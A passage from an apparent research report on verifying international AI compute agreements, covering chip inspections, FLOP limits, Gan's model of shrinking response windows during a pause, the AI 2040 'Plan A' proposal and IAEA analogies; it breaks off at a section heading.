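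In the worst case that Aarne and Petrie describe, a state secretly prepares a way around the protection and then applies it to a very large number of chips at once. If that state could also block changes to the rules by withholding its signature, other states' chips might stay restricted while its own were not. Other states would have little warning, and the interval would be about as short as if the protection had never existed. An inspectorate as cautious about chips as the IAEA is about nuclear material would have to assume that the workaround was ready, so it could expect the hardware to provide little extra time.

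Aarne and Petrie therefore still propose inspections. They would register the chips and send inspectors to randomly chosen sites to check that owners still had their chips and had not tampered with them. Inspectors would also supervise production and test a random sample of finished devices. Testing one in a thousand would give a 63% chance of detecting a batch of 1,000 compromised devices. Older chips without the mechanism would need their own register. They think a mature system might let most chips go largely untracked, but they don't expect that at the start.

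### What permitted users would pay

Scher and colleagues concede that under their treaty the world would give up some beneficial AI, the United States would give up its lead, and industry and financial markets would suffer. They also concede that verification could leak sensitive information and that governments could abuse their new powers over chips and researchers, although they think an unrestricted race carries a greater risk of authoritarian rule. They accept these drawbacks because they consider even a 10% chance of human extinction intolerable. Someone who thinks extinction is much less likely, or doubts that the treaty would prevent it, could reasonably reject the proposal.

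The strongest objection is that most of the burden would fall on people who never meant to break the rules. Continuous monitoring would cover all 100,000 chips in the earlier example based on Shavit's scheme, where inspectors examine 63 a month. Three ordinary servers with eight H100s each would bring a hospital or university under the regime. A military data centre would also come under it, even if its work had nothing to do with AI. Limits on speed and data exchange could slow legitimate work, and permitted work would have to stop altogether where verification methods were not yet good enough. Scher and colleagues themselves say research on those methods is at an early stage.

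They reply that other industries already operate under permanent inspection. The American nuclear regulator keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant, and American slaughterhouses can't operate without an inspector on site. Many companies already use chips in someone else's building through cloud computing. Sensitive sites could have more automated checks and fewer visits by foreigners, although other states might find that unfair. These precedents are only partly reassuring, because the inspectors in a power plant or slaughterhouse work for the country's own government, while a data centre would have to admit inspectors acting for a rival.

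Whether inspections are worth the burden depends on how long it takes to train a dangerous model on diverted chips. If training takes months even for a determined state, examining 63 chips a month would probably expose the attempt in time. If it takes a day, governments would have less than 24 hours to stop it, even if resident inspectors noticed within minutes.

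## The view that the response window is what matters

On this view, the interval that matters runs from the start of a secret programme until the other side can no longer make up for it. Its length depends on everything the two states have, including their computing power, their existing models and the time each needs to react, so a batch of chips has no conversion time of its own. If a state trains a powerful model in a day on diverted chips, the balance stays roughly the same if its rival already has a better model or can build one soon after hearing the news. But a state can gain an advantage even when inspectors discover its breach within a week, if the rival has run down its own programme and needs a year to restart it.

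Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, has turned this view into a mathematical model. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) models how long a country that has paused its AI development has to respond to a rival that secretly continues. In the model, the country has months at first, but this window shrinks as the pause goes on, even if nobody cheats.

### Plan A

The agreement Gan most wants to test is Plan A, a proposed deal between the United States and China. It comes from forecasters who earlier published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which the race to build AI smarter than humans ends in extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, by Thomas Larsen and five colleagues, describes a future they would prefer, in which humanity delays superintelligence until 2040, makes all AI research public and lets dozens of companies around the world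 catch up with the leaders. Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) call the plan a recommendation, not a prediction, in a launch post also titled *AI 2040*. In their scenario, superintelligence arrives in 2030 without the deal.

In Gan's summary, the two governments reach the deal in 2029. They stop raising AI capabilities in 2035, when the best systems match top human experts, and start again in 2040. During the pause, both sides declare their computing power, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and developers train models only in audited clusters.

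In addition to inspections, the AI Futures Project wants both sides to enter "a regime of mutually assured compute destruction". According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of a 2026 podcast interview with the plan's co-author Daniel Kokotajlo, the computing power built since the deal began would be destroyed if the deal collapsed. One means would be kill switches that each side holds over the other's chips.

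The pause is temporary partly because of cheating. *A short summary of AI 2040* argues that a permanent pause would almost certainly fall apart within years or decades, and that it could not stop every secret project. The longer it lasted, the greater the risk that somebody would develop superintelligence in secret. Gan's model describes one way that risk could grow.

### How long a follower needs to catch up

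The model has two countries, a leader and a follower. Capability runs from 0, where AI systems can automate the engineering work of machine learning, to 1, where they surpass human scientists in every field. At full speed the leader would get from 0 to 1 in 18 months. In the main example, both countries pause when the leader is at 0 and the follower is six months behind.

If the follower secretly continues, its progress has two sources:

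follower's progress per month = own research + δ × (leader's capability − follower's capability)

The first term is the follower's own research, which depends on its computing power and on how good its models already are, because better models speed up research. The second term is diffusion, the knowledge that reaches the follower from the leader. Diffusion closes a fixed share of the gap, δ, each month, so it contributes less as the gap narrows and nothing once the follower has caught up.

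Gan first works out the case in which own research runs at a constant speed, a. If the leader stands still and the gap at the start is G, the follower catches up after

T = ln(1 + δ × G ÷ a) ÷ δ

months. The fraction δ × G ÷ a compares the two sources at the start, and the logarithm appears because diffusion fades as the gap closes.

Suppose the leader is 29.5 points ahead, the follower gains one point a month through its own research, and diffusion closes 13.3% of the remaining gap each month. At first the follower gains 4.9 points a month, a rate that would close the gap in six months. But its gains shrink as the gap does, to about three points a month at the halfway point and little more than one near the end, so catching up takes 12 months.

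Gan takes the 12 months and the six-month lag from judgments by the AI Futures Project, then works backwards to find how strong the two sources of progress must be to produce them. In the full model, where research accelerates, diffusion closes 10.6% of the gap each month and initially supplies 81% of the follower's progress.

To get from catch-up time to the time available to inspectors, Gan subtracts the implementation delay, which is how long the leader needs to restart its own development once it knows about the breach:

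response window = catch-up time − implementation delay

If the leader needs two months to restart, inspectors have ten of the 12 months to discover the secret programme. Cochran complained that the IAEA's goals leave no time to act on a discovery. Gan's formula subtracts that time before calculating how fast inspectors must be. In the main example the leader can restart at once, so the response window equals the catch-up time.

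### Why the window shrinks while the gap stays the same

During the pause, both countries stop improving their models but keep installing chips. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that four times as much of it makes research twice as fast. A country's capacity for research therefore doubles every year, even if the country doesn't use it. A follower that breaks the agreement in month 12 can do its own research twice as fast as it could have on the first day, and one that breaks it in month 24 can do so four times as fast.

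In the points example, catch-up takes 8.2 months with own research of two points a month and 5.1 months with four. Gan's full model gives 8.61 and 5.74 months. The time falls by about half in two years, rather than to a quarter, because diffusion depends on the gap and is no faster than before.

A government would have to watch the chips to notice any of this, because the two countries' best models have not changed. A fixed standard for detection also stops working as the pause goes on. In Gan's example, a follower cheats in month 12 and inspectors discover it ten months later. This meets a one-year standard, which was suitable at the start of the pause, but the follower has already overtaken the leader.

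Gan assumes that the follower secretly runs its whole national programme. A state that diverts only some of its chips would have less computing power. Under the simple formula, a quarter of the computing power would halve the state's own research and lengthen the catch-up time at the start from 12 months to about 16. A hundredth would lengthen it to about 28 months. The real times would probably be longer, because the formula assumes that a small secret project learns from the leader as fast as a large one.

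How much the window shrinks also depends on whether the state can draw on new chips as its stock grows. A batch hidden on the first day is no larger two years later and needs just as long to catch up. Inspectors who reliably accounted for every chip produced after the agreement could therefore prevent much of the shrinking, even if they never found the chips hidden earlier.

### What it costs to deter cheating

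Having time to respond doesn't guarantee compliance. Each country must also prefer complying to cheating and be willing to pay for the monitoring. Gan represents the choice as a game in which each side either pauses or secretly advances. If both pause, each gets a payoff of 2.5, before subtracting the cost of monitoring. If both advance, each gets 1.0. If only one advances, it gets 3.2 and the other gets 0.6. These payoffs combine the chance of survival, the value of controlling the technology and the cost of development. Gan puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do.

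A country that complies gets a payoff of 2.5. If it cheats and inspectors are too late, it gets 3.2. If they discover the programme within the response window, the rival restarts, both race, and the cheater gets 1.0. Complying is at least as good as cheating once the chance of timely discovery reaches 32%.

Gan treats discovery as a random event with the same chance of occurring at any moment. With m expected discoveries a month and a window of w months,

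chance of discovery within the window = 1 − e^(−m × w)

For a 32% chance of detecting a secret programme within the response window, the monthly detection rate (m) times the window's length in months (w) must be 0.383. If the window halves, m has to double to keep the same chance. For a 12-month window, m is 0.032, so a secret programme would go undetected for 31 months on average.

There is also a limit to how much monitoring the two countries will pay for. Cooperation is worth 1.5 more to each country than racing (2.5 − 1.0), so neither will spend more than that on inspections. Gan sets the cost at 27 for each unit of m, so they will pay for at most 1.5 ÷ 27, or 0.0556 discoveries a month, which means an average wait of 18 months. At that rate, a window must last at least 0.383 ÷ 0.0556 = 6.89 months to give a 32% chance of discovery. Gan calls this the critical window.

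| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Longest average wait for discovery that still deters (months) | Would both countries pay for it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 31.3 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 | 26.8 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 22.5 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 18.5 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 | 15.0 | No |

The catch-up time falls to 6.89 months in month 18.9. After that, inspections could still deter cheating, but they would cost more than the agreement is worth to either side. If monitoring cost half as much, cooperation would hold until month 31.8. By then, the time left in the planned 36-month pause would be shorter than the follower's catch-up time, so the game would no longer apply. If monitoring cost twice as much, the agreement could not start.

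Delays in responding also shorten the agreement. If the leader needs one month to restart, the agreement's last date moves from month 18.9 to month 14.8, and if it needs two months, the date moves to month 10.9. Computing power that doubles every three months instead of six also moves it to month 10.9. Both countries could extend the agreement to month 25.5 by committing to the same amount of safety research and letting inspectors verify it. That would lower the risk of catastrophe during the pause and make cooperation worth more.

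Deterrence in this sense is a modest aim, because a country that cheats anyway still has a 68% chance of getting away with it. The IAEA's "high" detection probability is 90%. By the same formula, a 90% chance of timely discovery at a cost both countries would accept requires a window of about 41 months. Even at half the cost, it requires almost 21 months, which is longer than any window in Gan's examples. An agreement on these terms could therefore make cheating a poor bet, but it could not make a government confident of catching a violator.

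### Rivals that are more alike

The 12-month window applies to a follower that has much less computing power than the leader and advances mainly by learning from it. Gan also considers a follower that has as much computing power as the leader and relies entirely on its own research. This follower also starts six months behind, but it catches up in 4.4 months because it has more chips than the leader had when it made the same progress. Deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. At the original cost, that much monitoring rules out an agreement from the first day. At half the cost, the critical window falls to 3.45 months, so an agreement can begin.

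A lead in capability can make up for having no lead in chips. At the original cost and with no diffusion, a leader whose rival has equal computing power needs to be at least 11.6 months ahead for an agreement to start. If the rival has a quarter of the leader's computing power, 4.9 months is enough.

When countries have equally good models, a violator pulls ahead with its first secret step, so the response window as defined so far is zero. Gan therefore asks how large a lead would be decisive. If the violator must gain as much as a country progresses in its first 12 months at full speed, cooperation holds until month 12.4. If six months' progress is enough, cooperation never starts.

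### What the dates rest on

Gan's central result is a proof that catch-up time must fall towards zero if the leader stands still, the follower's research capacity keeps growing, and knowledge keeps flowing at the same rate. This part is hard to dispute. The model leaves out any build-up of better algorithms during the pause, and including it would strengthen the result.

The dates are much less well supported. Gan describes them as boundaries that hold for the chosen inputs, not estimates of how long a treaty would last. The six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time are judgments from a scenario. There is no evidence for how much a government values survival or controlling AI, and Gan chose the monitoring cost of 27 for illustration. That cost and the growth of computing power affect the date more than the other inputs Gan varies.

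The leader can cheat too, and the follower then needs time to respond. Gan derives the follower's window from the model but assumes the leader's stays at 12 months, even though the leader's stock of chips is also growing. If the leader's window shrinks as the follower's does, and 12 months of full-speed progress is decisive, the agreement ends in month 12.4 instead of 18.9.

Small changes to the payoffs matter as much. In the game, the two countries share control of the technology equally after an open race. If the leader would get 55% instead, the follower has less to gain from cooperating, and the date falls to month 10.8. The game also puts the risk of catastrophe in a race at 40%, while Gan's own simulation of the scenario produces 80%. At 80%, a leader that discovered cheating would rather stay paused than join the race, so its threat to restart would not be believable until safety research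 had made racing less dangerous. The agreement then works only between months 6.1 and 10.4. In a less dangerous scenario, where a race carries a 28% risk, cooperation is worth so little more than racing that the agreement lasts only until month 0.1.

Gan also assumes that the leader has lost once the follower passes it, but that isn't what happens in the simulation. A follower that cheats from the first day and goes undetected for all 36 months overtakes the paused leader, but the leader restarts with far more research capacity and still reaches the top of the scale first, in month 39.6. A breakout therefore benefits the follower only if a temporary lead is useful in itself, for instance because the follower can exploit it before either country reaches the top.

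A more basic objection is to the response Gan's game assumes, in which the leader answers a breach by resuming its own development. That makes sense if the danger is falling behind. But Scher and colleagues fear superintelligence whoever builds it, so for them a second racing programme would add to the danger. They would want governments to stop the violator before it has a dangerous system, however far ahead its rival is. On their assumptions, the response window is compute conversion time minus the time needed to intervene. Whether the interval depends on the chips or on the rivalry is therefore determined by whether the harm comes from the AI system itself or from the advantage it gives.

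### What this means for Plan A

Gan's dates don't apply to Plan A, because its pause lasts five years and begins at about the level of top human experts, roughly where Gan's scale ends. The effect still runs in the same direction, and two features of the plan would make it stronger. Public research speeds up diffusion, which shortens the catch-up time in Gan's model (halving diffusion lengthens it from 12 months to 14.9). The plan also lets dozens of companies catch up, which makes the rivals more alike.

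Under Gan's formula for equal rivals, a lead that a country could gain in 12 months at the start of a pause could be gained much faster five years later. A secret programme could gain it in about 16 days if computing power had doubled every six months, or in about two and a half months if it had doubled every year.

Tom Davidson raises the same concern without the mathematics, in a criticism that Larsen (2026) reports in *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*. Davidson calls the chips that accumulate under the deal "dry tinder" because, if the rules broke down, their owners could quickly redirect them to the research the deal had held back. Larsen responds that a variant of the plan could restrain AI mainly by limiting computing power, and only secondarily by limiting algorithms. He also expects this variant to be easier to enforce. In Gan's terms, it would slow the shrinking of the response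 window by addressing its cause.

Plan A's answer is to destroy the chips built since the deal. If that worked, a violator would lose the growth in computing power that had shortened its catch-up time. But it would work only on chips the other side could reach, and a state preparing to cheat would start with chips that had no working switch. Openness may also offset some of its own drawbacks by making enforcement easier. The interview with Kokotajlo lists easier enforcement among the benefits of public research, and in Gan's model cheaper monitoring makes an agreement last longer.

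### A state-level plan for chips

The IAEA already plans inspections around the acquisition paths open to each state, and the foreword to its 2022 glossary describes a growing emphasis on the "State as a whole". Analysts could draw up similar paths for AI. A state might move chips from a declared data centre to a hidden one and train a model there, or train it in the declared data centre and disguise the work as something permitted. It might also assemble a secret cluster from smuggled chips, or expel the inspectors and train openly. On the first path, the state has to remove the chips, install them elsewhere, power them and run the training, and inspectors need to notice only one of these steps in time. A state with an empty data centre and experienced engineers would complete these steps faster than a state with neither, so the same 10,000 missing chips would call for different inspection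 schedules in the two countries.

Gan's model suggests two changes to the IAEA's method. The first is to let the end point of an acquisition path move. A nuclear path ends at one significant quantity of weapon-usable metal, whatever other countries possess. If the danger from AI lies in overtaking a rival, the path ends at the rival's level, and inspectors would have to revise their plan for one state whenever another state's programme changed. The second change is to base the amount of monitoring on the temptation to cheat, which no inspector can measure. The IAEA's analysts disregard a state's intentions. An inspectorate could adopt only the first change and still assume, as the IAEA does, that any state might cheat.

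Different inspection schedules for different states would be harder to defend than in the nuclear case. The Non-Proliferation Treaty obliges only states without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA safeguards, but an AI agreement would have to cover the two strongest powers. Each would compare its own inspections with the other's. Inspections would also have to become more frequent over time. In Gan's main example, the monitoring needed to deter the follower roughly doubles in two years, although the follower has broken no rule and its best model has not improved.

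## What counts as the dangerous result and when the clock starts

To estimate how long diverted chips take to become dangerous, a planner has to specify what the state is trying to produce with them. For nuclear material, the IAEA estimates the time needed to make the metal components of a weapon. For AI, there are at least four possible end points: a model trained above a FLOP limit, a model with a named dangerous capability, enough running copies of a model to do harm, and a decisive lead over a rival. Much of the disagreement about how long it takes comes from people assuming different end points.

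### Four candidates for the end point

A FLOP limit is the easiest to define, and both Shavit's scheme and the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues use one. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can confidently predict that before training it, so they use computation as a proxy. Their treaty treats unauthorised development that breaks the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever the developer intended. INFCIRC/153 similarly covers diversion "for purposes unknown". A FLOP limit close to the size of the largest training runs supports the view that inspectors have months, but a much lower limit supports the opposite view, because a large cluster could pass it in a day.

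A named capability, such as helping to make a biological weapon or automating AI research, is closer to what people fear, but harder for inspectors to check. IAEA inspectors can count centrifuges and detect traces of fissile material without being as capable as the people they inspect. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that this isn't true of inspectors who judge what an AI system can do.

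A state may also need only a small change to a model it already has. In *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage imagines a company disabling an important safety feature because it slows down automated AI research. He thinks such a specific change could conceivably take hours, minutes or even seconds, but says the most dangerous activities may take months and that nobody knows yet. If a suitable model exists and a change like this counts as the dangerous result, no inspection schedule may be fast enough.

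The number of running copies matters if the harm comes from scale. One copy of a model that can do a researcher's work changes little, but 100,000 copies could amount to a national research programme. Scher and colleagues write that once a model can cause catastrophic harm just by running, governments have to control its use as well as its training, which requires more invasive measures. Their treaty is meant to stop development before that point.

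With this end point, waiting doesn't make up for a shortage of chips. Given enough years, a small cluster can in principle finish a large training run, but it can never run 100,000 copies at once. A state that has the weights and enough chips can start the copies almost immediately, so this end point also points to an interval close to zero.

A decisive lead is the end point in Gan's model and the natural choice if the response window is what matters. Inspectors can't detect it by checking any one data centre, because it depends on how two countries' best AI models compare.

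Gan's model also gives a reason to think the danger may begin before a training run ends. It divides the risk of catastrophe into two parts. One comes from using a capable AI model and builds up month by month. The other comes from training a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet, and builds up with each gain in capability. Gan assumes the two contribute equally at full speed. If training itself is dangerous, inspectors would need to intervene before the run finishes.

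### The IAEA's assumptions applied strictly to chips

Compute conversion time starts when chips leave control. That moment is fairly clear if the chips are removed from a building. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a chain of custody, a record of who is responsible for each advanced chip, so that the latest holder answers for any that disappear. Such a record would also help to date the loss. But a state can also put chips to forbidden use without moving them, and then there are no missing chips to show when the time started.

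Breakout time starts when a state decides to violate an agreement. Unlike conversion time, it includes anything the state prepares in secret before it touches the chips. Brundage notes that the nuclear agreement with Iran was designed to keep the country's breakout time at around a year.

Each of the IAEA's assumptions about a well-prepared state has a counterpart for chips:

- All the facilities exist. An empty data centre is waiting, with power, cooling and network cables.
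- The state has tested its processes. The AI equivalent of a dummy component is a practice run on a small cluster. The draft treaty would allow anyone to train with less than 10^22 FLOP without approval, so a state could find many of the faults in its software legally.
- The non-nuclear parts are ready. The state has collected its training data and built the tools for using the finished model.
- Transport doesn't count. The journey from the declared data centre to the hidden one drops out.

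On this reading, the state has already built the data centre and written the software, so only the running time remains. Installing the chips in the waiting racks could count as either transport or conversion, and the strictest reading also excludes installation.

Even a strict planner has to treat the chips as missing until the state diverts them, while assuming that everything else is ready. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Girish Sastry and colleagues, compares AI training with uranium enrichment, but points out that chips are where the process happens. The material being processed is data, so in that comparison chips are more like centrifuges than uranium. An inspector who presumed that all facilities exist would therefore have to presume that the chips exist too. The state would then have no need to divert any chips, and there would be no point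 in counting them.

Centrifuge plants also show how fast a declared site can change its purpose. Cochran quotes an analysis by Marvin Miller, who estimates that a centrifuge plant needs hours to reach full production after a modification. The older gaseous diffusion plants needed months. A data centre can switch to a forbidden training run without any rebuilding.

Relaxing the strict reading makes sense for particular states. The IAEA now plans around six state-specific factors, including the state's technical capabilities. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to frontier AI research. It is therefore reasonable to assume that the United States and China have well-tested training software, but much less so for most other countries.

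Inspectors can also check part of the assumption about data centres. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that satellites reliably detect sites that draw more than 10 megawatts, or about 10,000 H100-equivalents, because their cooling equipment is unusually large for the building. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same air-cooled units as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. A planner could therefore assume that any state has a hidden room for 1,000 chips, but allow construction time for 50,000 unless somebody had seen a suitable building. Relying on this rule alone would be risky, because the 10-megawatt figure comes from a single open analysis of sites that nobody was trying to hide, and Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

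If the strict interval is too short for any practical schedule of visits, that is a reason to add other safeguards. Relaxing the assumptions would lengthen the estimate without making it more accurate.

### A significant quantity for compute

The IAEA can express a significant quantity in kilograms because a bomb of a given design needs a given amount of material. Chips do not get used up, so 100 of them working for ten days do as much computation as 1,000 working for one. A significant quantity of chips therefore needs a period attached:

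number of chips = FLOP limit ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × period)

Koopmanschap and Barten define a compute threshold as the quantity above which a violation becomes possible, which is close to the IAEA's definition of a significant quantity. They note that a treaty can state the compute threshold as total FLOP or as FLOP per second, and Scher and colleagues use both.

Their treaty bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP and requires approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24. They set the upper limit below the size at which they expect danger, which leaves some margin for better algorithms. The limit is slightly below the training compute of models near the frontier at the time, such as the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Models trained with 10^22 FLOP have so far seemed harmless.

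A separate limit for models that already exist when the treaty takes effect bans further training of more than 10^23 FLOP. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, and developers had published the weights of many of them. Scher and colleagues don't think anyone can stop people from using these models, but they think preventing large modifications is feasible.

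The limit on unmonitored clusters, 16 H100-equivalents, fits the limits on training from scratch. At half their peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, 16 H100s take 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. They cost about $500,000 in 2025, so very few individuals own that many. A lower limit would be harder to enforce, because Scher and colleagues already expect clusters of fewer than 100 chips to be difficult to find. The cluster limit restricts post-training less, since 16 H100s would reach 10^23 FLOP in 73 days. Scher and colleagues call their numbers guesses that need further study. In an emergency, the head of the treaty's technical body could change the limits immediately, for up to thirty days.

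Other proposals set very different limits. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals, four of which give numbers: the draft treaty, *Building the Pause Button* by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* by Anthony Aguirre. The table converts their limits on computing speed into numbers of H100s, assuming 10^15 FLOP per second each. It uses the same speed to calculate how many chips would reach the banned amount of computation in 90 days.

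| Proposal | Training banned above (FLOP) | H100s that reach the ban in 90 days | Clusters regulated above (H100s) | Clusters banned above (H100s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 | 130 | 16 | no figure |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 | 1,300 | no figure | no figure |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 | 130,000 | 100 | 10,000 |
| Aguirre | 10^27 | 130,000 | 1,000 | 100,000 |

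The highest ban limit is a thousand times the lowest. With 10,000 H100s, exceeding the lowest would take 1.2 days, and exceeding the highest would take more than three years. By comparison, Cochran's organisation and the IAEA differ over plutonium by a factor of about eight. The choice of limit largely determines whether the answer is days or years, even before utilisation and construction speed are considered.

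Two of the proposals also cap cluster size, which implies a minimum time for a permitted cluster to reach the amount of training compute they ban. Running at full speed, the largest permitted cluster would take over three years under Miotti and colleagues' proposal and about four months under Aguirre's.

Whatever the number, inspectors would have to apply it to a whole state rather than to each building. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), by Scher and Lisa Thiergart, warns that a state could combine many separate clusters of 5,000 chips for one training run and could probably hide each of them. The IAEA faces a similar problem with protracted diversion.

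### Three cases, according to what the state already has

How much computation remains also depends on the model the state starts with. The IAEA sorts nuclear material by the processing it still needs, and a planner could sort diverted chips similarly. The chip classification below is original to this report and meant for comparison, and it is not an established standard. The times in the last column are the IAEA's and apply only to nuclear material.

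| What the state has besides the chips | Work still to do | Closest IAEA category | IAEA conversion time and timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights already beyond the limit | Load the model and run it | Unirradiated direct-use material, such as plutonium metal | 7 days to 3 weeks; goal of one month |
| Weights that need post-training | Post-train, then run | Irradiated direct-use material, such as plutonium in spent fuel | 1–3 months; goal of three months |
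| Data and code only | Train from scratch, then run | Indirect-use material, such as low-enriched uranium | 3–12 months; goal of one year |

The two systems put their categories in the same order, but the times differ, since loading an existing model may take only hours. Inspectors can measure whether uranium is enriched, but identical chips could belong in any row of the table, depending on which files the state has. Inspectors who account for every missing chip could therefore still choose the wrong row. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that people can copy and distribute weights without the physical constraints that apply to fissile material.

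An inspectorate as cautious as the IAEA would have to assume that a state has any weights it could plausibly have downloaded or stolen. If a developer published a dangerous model, or thieves stole and published it, every state's chips would move to the top row at once. Sastry and colleagues see no obvious nuclear parallel to the release of weights.

The top row also depends on which end point the planner has chosen. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train, five times the limit in the draft treaty. Any state with a few suitable chips has therefore already passed an end point defined by FLOP, but not one defined by capability, if Scher and colleagues are right that models of roughly this size are not yet dangerous. Their treaty deals with the mismatch by allowing people to run such models and limiting only further training.

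### The objection that capability has no end point

A sceptic could object that AI training has no clear point at which the result becomes dangerous. A given bomb design produces no nuclear explosion if it has too little plutonium, but a model trained with slightly less than 10^24 FLOP is about as capable as one trained with slightly more. In Gan's model, capability is a continuous index, and the danger added by each further step rises smoothly to nine times its starting level. If there is no point at which a state has finished something dangerous, it makes no sense to ask how long finishing takes, and the analogy with conversion time fails.

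*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* bases a related conclusion on the difficulty of measuring capabilities. A proposal that ignores this difficulty would copy the institution "without its epistemic foundation".

The reply to the argument from continuity is that the IAEA's quantities are conventions too. Cochran's organisation estimates that a highly skilled builder needs 1 kg of plutonium for a one-kiloton bomb. The IAEA uses its provisional figure of 8 kg regardless of the bomb's size or the builder's skill.

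The 20% boundary between low-enriched and highly enriched uranium also divides a continuous scale, so nearly identical material can be treated very differently. Cochran gives the example of 375 kg of uranium enriched to about 20%, which contains 75 kg of uranium-235. Just below the boundary, it counts as one significant quantity, and the timeliness goal is a year. At the boundary, it counts as three, and the goal is a month.

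Other arms control treaties also limit continuous quantities. Scher and colleagues cite the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, although a 160-kiloton test would have been little different. Supporters of the analogy between chips and uranium don't need a sharp boundary either. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, compares how computing power affects AI capabilities with how the amount of fissile material affects a weapon's yield, and both are matters of degree.

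Even if danger rises smoothly, governments can still define an interval by deciding how much risk to accept. Under Gan's formulas, the cumulative risk of catastrophe for a leader developing at full speed reaches 10% after about ten months and 25% after about 14. Two governments that accepted those inputs, but set their limits at 10% and 25%, would agree that there was an interval and differ by about four months on its length.

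The reply gives weaker support for any particular FLOP limit. Weapon designers have tested nuclear bombs, so estimates of how much plutonium one needs have some physical basis. Nobody has observed the event that a FLOP limit is supposed to prevent, and Scher and colleagues say nobody knows what scale of training would be dangerous. The right limit also falls as algorithms improve, whereas the plutonium needed for a given bomb design stays the same.

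The objection about measurement remains strong against an end point defined by capability, and is even stronger against a decisive lead, which requires measuring two countries. It is weaker against a FLOP limit. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) summarises Baker as arguing that verification may be manageable if it concentrates on things inspectors can check, such as chips. Inspectors could therefore use a FLOP limit as their end point even if governments cared more about capabilities or leads, as long as the limit was low enough for a state to cross it well before it had anything dangerous. The interval between inspections would then be shorter than the time to actual harm. The IAEA accepts a similar gap between finished metal components and a usable bomb.

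## How long training runs last and how far they can be shortened

The time a state needs to reach a given FLOP limit depends mainly on how many chips it has. The table calculates training time as total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × peak speed × utilisation), for H100s with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second and 40% utilisation. The smallest run, 10^24 FLOP, matches the limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. OpenAI's GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, and 5 × 10^26 is somewhat more than xAI's Grok 3 took in 2025.

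| Total FLOP | 1,000 H100s | 10,000 H100s | 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 29 days | 2.9 days | 7 hours |
| 2 × 10^25 | 19 months | 58 days | 5.8 days |
| 5 × 10^26 | 40 years | 4 years | 145 days |

Estimates of run length depend heavily on the assumed chip speed. Scher and colleagues estimate that 10,000 chips would take 1.2 days to perform 10^24 FLOP, assuming 50% utilisation and 8-bit arithmetic, in which an H100 is twice as fast as in 16-bit. Shavit assumes 16-bit arithmetic and 100% utilisation. Either set of assumptions makes runs 2.5 times shorter than in the table. Better engineering is unlikely to close that gap soon. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI trends, finds that utilisation has risen by a factor of only about 1.1 a year, though it has estimates for just 22 models.

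The table also assumes that ten times as many chips would finish a training run ten times as fast. Real clusters speed up by less than that, and the size of the shortfall determines whether a state with a very large stock of chips could train a new model in days.

### What developers have done

Epoch AI also lists how long developers took to train well-known models. The last column below gives the number of H100s that would have done each training run in the same time at 40% utilisation. Some developers used other chips, so this column measures training speed rather than how many chips they had.

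| Model | Year | Total FLOP | Days | Equivalent H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 3.1 × 10^23 | 15 | 600 |
| PaLM | 2022 | 2.5 × 10^24 | 64 | 1,100 |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 95 | 6,400 |
| Falcon-180B | 2023 | 3.8 × 10^24 | 180 | 610 |
| MegaScale production run | 2024 | 3.9 × 10^24 | 21 | 5,400 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 89 | 12,400 |
| Grok 3 | 2025 | 3.5 × 10^26 | 90 | 113,000 |
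| EXAONE 4.0 (32B) | 2025 | 2.7 × 10^24 | 133 | 590 |

Grok 3 took about 17 times as much computation to train as GPT-4 but almost the same number of days, because xAI used far more computing power. Falcon-180B needed nearly the same amount of computation as the MegaScale run by the Chinese company ByteDance, but Falcon-180B took 180 days and the MegaScale run took 21. DeepSeek-V3 needed a similar amount, about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and by the formula 10,000 H100s would train it in about nine days.

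So the familiar figure of about three months reflects how developers have chosen to use the chips they had, rather than a property of the models. This weakens the case for an inspection interval of months. The newest language model in Epoch AI's list dates from July 2025, so the list doesn't show whether developers have changed their habits since.

Up to then, runs were getting longer. Epoch AI found that training time had grown about 1.4-fold a year (90% confidence interval 1.3 to 1.5) among 38 language models released since 2020 that were among the five largest by computation when they came out. Longer runs account for about a third of the growth in training computation since 2018.

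### Why runs don't last for years

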